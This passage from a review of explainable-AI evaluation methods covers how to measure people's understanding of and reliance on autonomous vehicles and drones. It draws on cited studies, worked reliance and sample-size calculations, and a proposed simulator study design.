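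| Prediction of the next action | Whether their mental model works in the scenes tested | Whether they would use it while busy with something else | The online CW-Net studies that MIT News describes |
| Behaviour | Whether people take over or choose correctly | Why they succeeded or failed | COGLE's small effect on choosing drones, which Stefik and colleagues reported |

People's behaviour is the measure most closely tied to safety, but it depends on many things besides understanding, including reflexes and lighting. Asking people to predict what the vehicle will do is a better test of their mental model, though they can predict correctly for the wrong reason. The safety driver who wrongly thought that CW-Net's planner was stopping for the cyclist would have predicted every stop. A prediction test therefore has to include scenes in which a true belief and a likely false one lead to different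 predictions.

### Finding out what people believe

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) hypothesizes that good, satisfying explanations help users form a good mental model of the system, which helps them trust it appropriately and perform well with it. Much of the research in this area takes these hypotheses for granted. The paper recommends measuring each step separately.

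A short questionnaire measures satisfaction, with items such as whether an explanation has enough detail and helps the user judge when to trust the system. Eight volunteers used it to rate good explanations of familiar technology, such as cruise control, and deliberately bad ones that were sparse and contained irrelevant details and errors. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. At most, this test shows that the questionnaire can detect an obviously poor explanation, and a fluent but false one might still score well.

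Researchers can study the mental model itself in many ways, such as asking people to think aloud as they use a system, draw a diagram of how it works, look for mistakes in an explanation of it, or predict its behaviour in test cases. Diagrams are detailed but slow to make. Predictions are quick, but Hoffman and colleagues advise asking people to rate their confidence and give a reason for each one. They also recommend using more than one method. In one study they cite, people who drew better diagrams did not make better predictions. In another, people controlled a simulated industrial process well even though their understanding of it was limited or wrong.

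Researchers can score an open-ended answer by breaking it into separate claims and comparing them with an expert's. Suppose an expert makes five claims to explain why a drone turned back, and an operator makes four, three of which match the expert's. The operator has covered 60% of the expert's claims, and 75% of the operator's own claims are correct. Reporting both figures prevents someone from scoring well by listing every reason they can think of.

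This kind of scoring depends on the expert being right. An expert who shared the safety driver's mistaken belief that CW-Net's planner had stopped for the cyclist would have marked that belief as correct. For vehicles, the software's logs or a replay of the scene with the suspected cause removed would be a more reliable source of correct answers.

### When the test changes how people think

Predicting a machine's decision is a proxy task if the person's real job is to make their own decision with the machine's help. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two kinds of task using 24 photographs of meals. In one experiment, 183 people predicted whether an AI would judge that a meal's fat content was above a certain level. In the other, 102 people made this judgement themselves, and most of them saw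 the AI's recommendation. The AI explained its decisions either by showing similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

People predicting the AI's decisions trusted it more when it explained them with similar meals, while people making their own decisions trusted it more when it listed ingredients. But the ingredient lists were worse at helping that second group notice the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with ingredient lists and 63% with similar meals. The prediction task would not have revealed this difference, because people predicted the AI's decisions equally well with both explanations.

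The overall accuracy figures also need to be compared with the AI's own accuracy. People judged 46% of the meals correctly without the AI, 68% with its recommendations and 74% with recommendations and explanations. The AI itself was right 75% of the time, so people could have done as well by copying it.

In a third study, 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar meals, as people in the prediction task had. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made participants pay more attention to the explanations than they normally would. If so, thinking aloud can reveal a person's mental model but also change how they use an explanation.

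The criticism of prediction tasks applies less when the person tested is a safety driver, whose real job includes predicting whether the car will brake. But it applies to experiments where researchers pause a video and ask viewers what will happen next, because the pause gives viewers more time to think than a driver would have in traffic.

### Novices, experts and the cost of paying attention

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) measured situation awareness and performance in separate experiments, because stopping people to question them disrupts their work. In both experiments, a software-controlled robot helped to gather materials for a house in the building game Minecraft. The robot gave no explanation, displayed a short phrase about its current decision, or displayed the whole decision tree it was following.

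In the first experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions every two minutes. Both kinds of explanation helped them understand the robot's decisions, but only the decision tree helped them predict its behaviour. In the second, 30 people built the house with the robot as fast as they could. The 13 slower players, whom the researchers called novices, finished sooner with the short phrase than with the decision tree or no explanation. The 17 faster players, or experts, took longer when they had explanations. Overall, participants still rated the robot with the decision tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one without explanations.

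A designer who looked only at awareness or ratings would have chosen the decision tree, but it made nobody faster. Paleja and colleagues think the experts already knew roughly what a helpful robot would do, so reading about it wasted their time. Chiyah Garcia's team gave a similar explanation for why experts preferred terse answers about underwater vehicles.

The evidence for a difference between novices and experts is still limited. The researchers split the players into these groups after seeing two clusters in how fast they had built the house alone, and even the novices had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. Speed is also only one goal, and an operator who takes slightly longer but notices more of a drone's mistakes may be doing a better job.

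### More correct responses, fewer errors caught

An explanation can make people's decisions more accurate without teaching them when to doubt the vehicle. Suppose a vehicle acts correctly in 90% of events, and a supervisor can accept or override each action. Without explanations, the supervisor accepts 80% of actions, whether they are right or wrong. With explanations, this rises to 95%, again whether they are right or wrong. In 1,000 events, the results would be:

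| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions accepted | 720 of 900 | 855 of 900 |
| Wrong actions overridden | 20 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Correct responses | 740 (74%) | 860 (86%) |
| Needless overrides | 180 | 45 |
| Errors missed | 80 | 95 |

Correct responses rise from 74% to 86%, but the share of errors caught falls from 20% to 5%. If the vehicle is right with probability p and the supervisor accepts actions at a rate a regardless of whether they are right, then:

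share of correct responses = pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)

When p is 0.9, this equals 0.1 + 0.8a, so accepting more actions always raises the score. A supervisor who accepted everything would score 90% and catch no errors.

Whether the explanations help overall depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. In the example, they prevent 135 needless overrides but lead the supervisor to miss 15 more errors, so they do more harm than good if a missed error is more than nine times as harmful as a needless override. Failing to stop a car heading for a cyclist would be far worse than that. Studies should therefore report separately how often people accept correct actions and how often they accept wrong ones.

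Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, found a similar problem in audits of possible cyberattacks on drones. They divided 57 people equally into three groups, and each person checked 20 alerts after the event. The detection software's verdicts were correct for 14 of the alerts. One group saw only these verdicts. Another also had a dashboard that showed which data had influenced each verdict and let people test what would change it. The third could get the same evidence by asking a language model questions.

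| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Decided correctly | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Kept a correct first answer when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

People rated the conversation slightly more useful than the dashboard, but their decisions were no more accurate with it, and they were less likely to keep a correct answer when the software's verdict differed. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made the verdict easier to accept without checking the data. With either interface, people did not do much better than the 70% accuracy they would have reached by accepting every verdict.

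The averages also give a rough estimate of how many errors people caught, assuming each decision was whether to accept the verdict. People rejected about 30% of wrong verdicts without explanations, 30% with the dashboard and 20% with the conversation. They accepted about 76% of correct verdicts without explanations and 93% with either interface. On this estimate, the dashboard helped people accept correct verdicts without making them miss more errors overall. The dashboard's figure for keeping correct first answers may look worse because it leaves out errors that people missed at first and caught later.

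The participants had experience with AI, but the researchers did not require experience with drones or security. Nguyen's team also tested for differences across all three groups but did not report a test comparing the dashboard directly with the conversation. *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026) reports similar ratings. Of its 20 participants, 12 found a chatbot more useful than a dashboard and two found it less useful, but neither interface was better overall.

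### How many people a study needs

A common rule is that a study comparing two groups needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level. Here d is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, where 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance.

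| Difference in standard deviations | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 64 |
| 0.8 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 7 |

With seven people per group, as in the 2018 underwater-vehicle experiment, a study can reliably detect only effects of about 1.5 standard deviations or more. An effect that large would put the average person in one group above about 93% of the other group, which a change of wording is unlikely to do. A small study can still find a significant difference by luck, but it will then usually overestimate the effect, because only a large difference can reach significance in a small sample.

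The rule can also help identify doubtful results. In Nguyen's study, people who began with a wrong answer switched to the software's correct one 35% of the time without explanations and about half the time with them. Individual scores varied so much that this difference is only about 0.36 standard deviations. Detecting it reliably would take more than 120 people per group. The study had 19 per group, yet the researchers report a p-value of 0.004. They may have counted several results from one person as if they came from different people. The result for overall accuracy is more believable because it is about what 57 separate scores would produce.

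Researchers need fewer people if they test everyone both with and without explanations. If each person's two scores have a correlation of 0.5, detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations takes about 32 people in total, instead of 128 with two separate groups. However, people who see explanations first may also do better without them afterwards, because they remember what they learned.

### Choosing a control message

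A message can get someone's attention or reassure them without telling them anything useful. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested this with a meal-planning app. Thirty people planned meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and a third saw empty ones. For example, one empty explanation said the app needed personal details because "they are necessary for the algorithm".

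People gave similar trust ratings whether the explanation was empty or real, and mostly lower ratings when there was none. Four of the ten people in each group with explanations chose the salad, but nobody in the group without them did. The groups were too small for firm conclusions, and the researchers did not test for significance. They suggest that future studies use an empty explanation as a comparison, because a benefit might come from seeing any explanation at all rather than from what it says.

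Poor explanations can lower people's trust in a system instead of raising it. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge, with advice from an AI, whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the advice when they saw plausible but unfaithful explanations than when they saw none. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.

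A false explanation can also change how people judge the driving. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people videos of simulated drives. Each drive had three versions with identical driving but different explanations. Confidence in the car's driving averaged 5.16 out of 10 when the explanation was correct, 3.68 when the car gave the wrong reason for its action, and 2.84 when it also described the wrong action. A rating of the driving therefore partly measures the explanation, although people may reasonably worry that a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist will drive badly too. A false message also makes a poor control, since a true explanation might seem helpful only because the false one did harm.

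A vehicle study could use three kinds of comparison:

- **No message** shows whether the explanation has any effect, including by getting the person's attention.
- **An empty message**, such as "The car is braking because its system requires it", shows whether the reason adds anything if both messages appear at the same moment and are about the same length.
- **Other true information**, such as the car's speed and steering, shows whether the explanation is more useful than something else that could fill the screen. One of the online CW-Net studies used this comparison.

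### Videos, real vehicles and rare failures

Online videos let researchers show many people the same event, including a crash. In *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 270 people who watched simulated driving. They measured satisfaction, perceived risk, trust, emotional experience and intention to use the car, none of which measures whether people understood what the car was doing.

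Video viewers are also in no danger and have nothing else to do. The videos in Kaufman's study lasted only 10 to 30 seconds, so participants could expect something to happen soon. A real safety driver may watch the road for hours without needing to act.

Tests in real vehicles include the movement, risk and boredom that videos lack, but they are expensive and harder to repeat exactly. They usually involve few people and need a safety driver who can prevent a crash. The CW-Net study included both online and in-vehicle tests, but using the same scenes and questions in both would show more directly whether online results carry over to a car.

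Rare failures are a problem for both methods. If a vehicle makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 events, researchers would have to observe about 3,000 events to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. Experiments therefore include far more errors than a good vehicle would make. The AI was wrong on 30% of the alerts in Nguyen's study and 25% of the meals in Buçinca's. Psychologists have found that in visual searches, such as checking luggage for weapons, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. An operator of a reliable drone would probably catch a smaller share of its errors than participants in these experiments do.

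Short studies also can't show how passengers respond once the novelty has worn off. In the *When2Talk* (2026) experiment on when a car should speak, sessions took about an hour, and 33 of the 41 passengers had no experience with automated vehicles. Someone who rides in such a car every day might stop listening to its messages, or learn how it behaves well enough not to need them.

### A study that would avoid these faults

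Suppose researchers want to know whether a display like CW-Net's helps people notice a planner's mistakes. They could run the car's real planner in a driving simulator, where nobody would be hurt if a participant missed an error. The study could work as follows:

1. Recruit ordinary drivers and trained safety drivers, and decide before the study how to classify their experience. Analyse the two populations separately.
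2. Assign people at random to see no message, an empty message or the concepts that the planner is using. The empty message appears whenever the concepts would.
3. Hold several sessions over a few weeks. Most drives go well, and a serious failure comes only after people have become used to the car.
4. Include pairs of events that look the same from outside but have different causes, such as a stop that the planner chose and one that the backup brakes forced.
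5. Record how often people take over when the car is wrong and how often they do so needlessly, and report the two separately.
6. In the last session, turn off the messages and ask people to predict the car's behaviour in new scenes, with a reason and a confidence rating for each prediction. Check the reasons by replaying the scenes in the planner with the suspected cause changed.
7. Collect ratings of trust and satisfaction at the end, and do not use them as a substitute for the other measures.

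The main result could be whether each person catches the first serious failure, since they will be more alert for the next one. This also gives one result per person, so nobody counts twice. To detect a difference as large as the one in the reliance example, between 20% and 5% of errors caught, the study would need about 78 people per group:

16 × 0.125 × 0.875 / 0.15² ≈ 78

Here 0.125 is the average of the two rates, 0.875 is one minus that average, and 0.15 is the difference between the rates. With three groups, the study would need 234 ordinary drivers. Finding as many trained safety drivers would be hard, so their part of the study could detect only larger effects unless several companies took part.

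A smaller group could then repeat the paired stops in a real car on a closed track, with an independent safety driver ready to brake. If participants caught far fewer errors there than in the simulator, researchers would know not to rely on the simulator's figures to decide whether the display is safe on the road.
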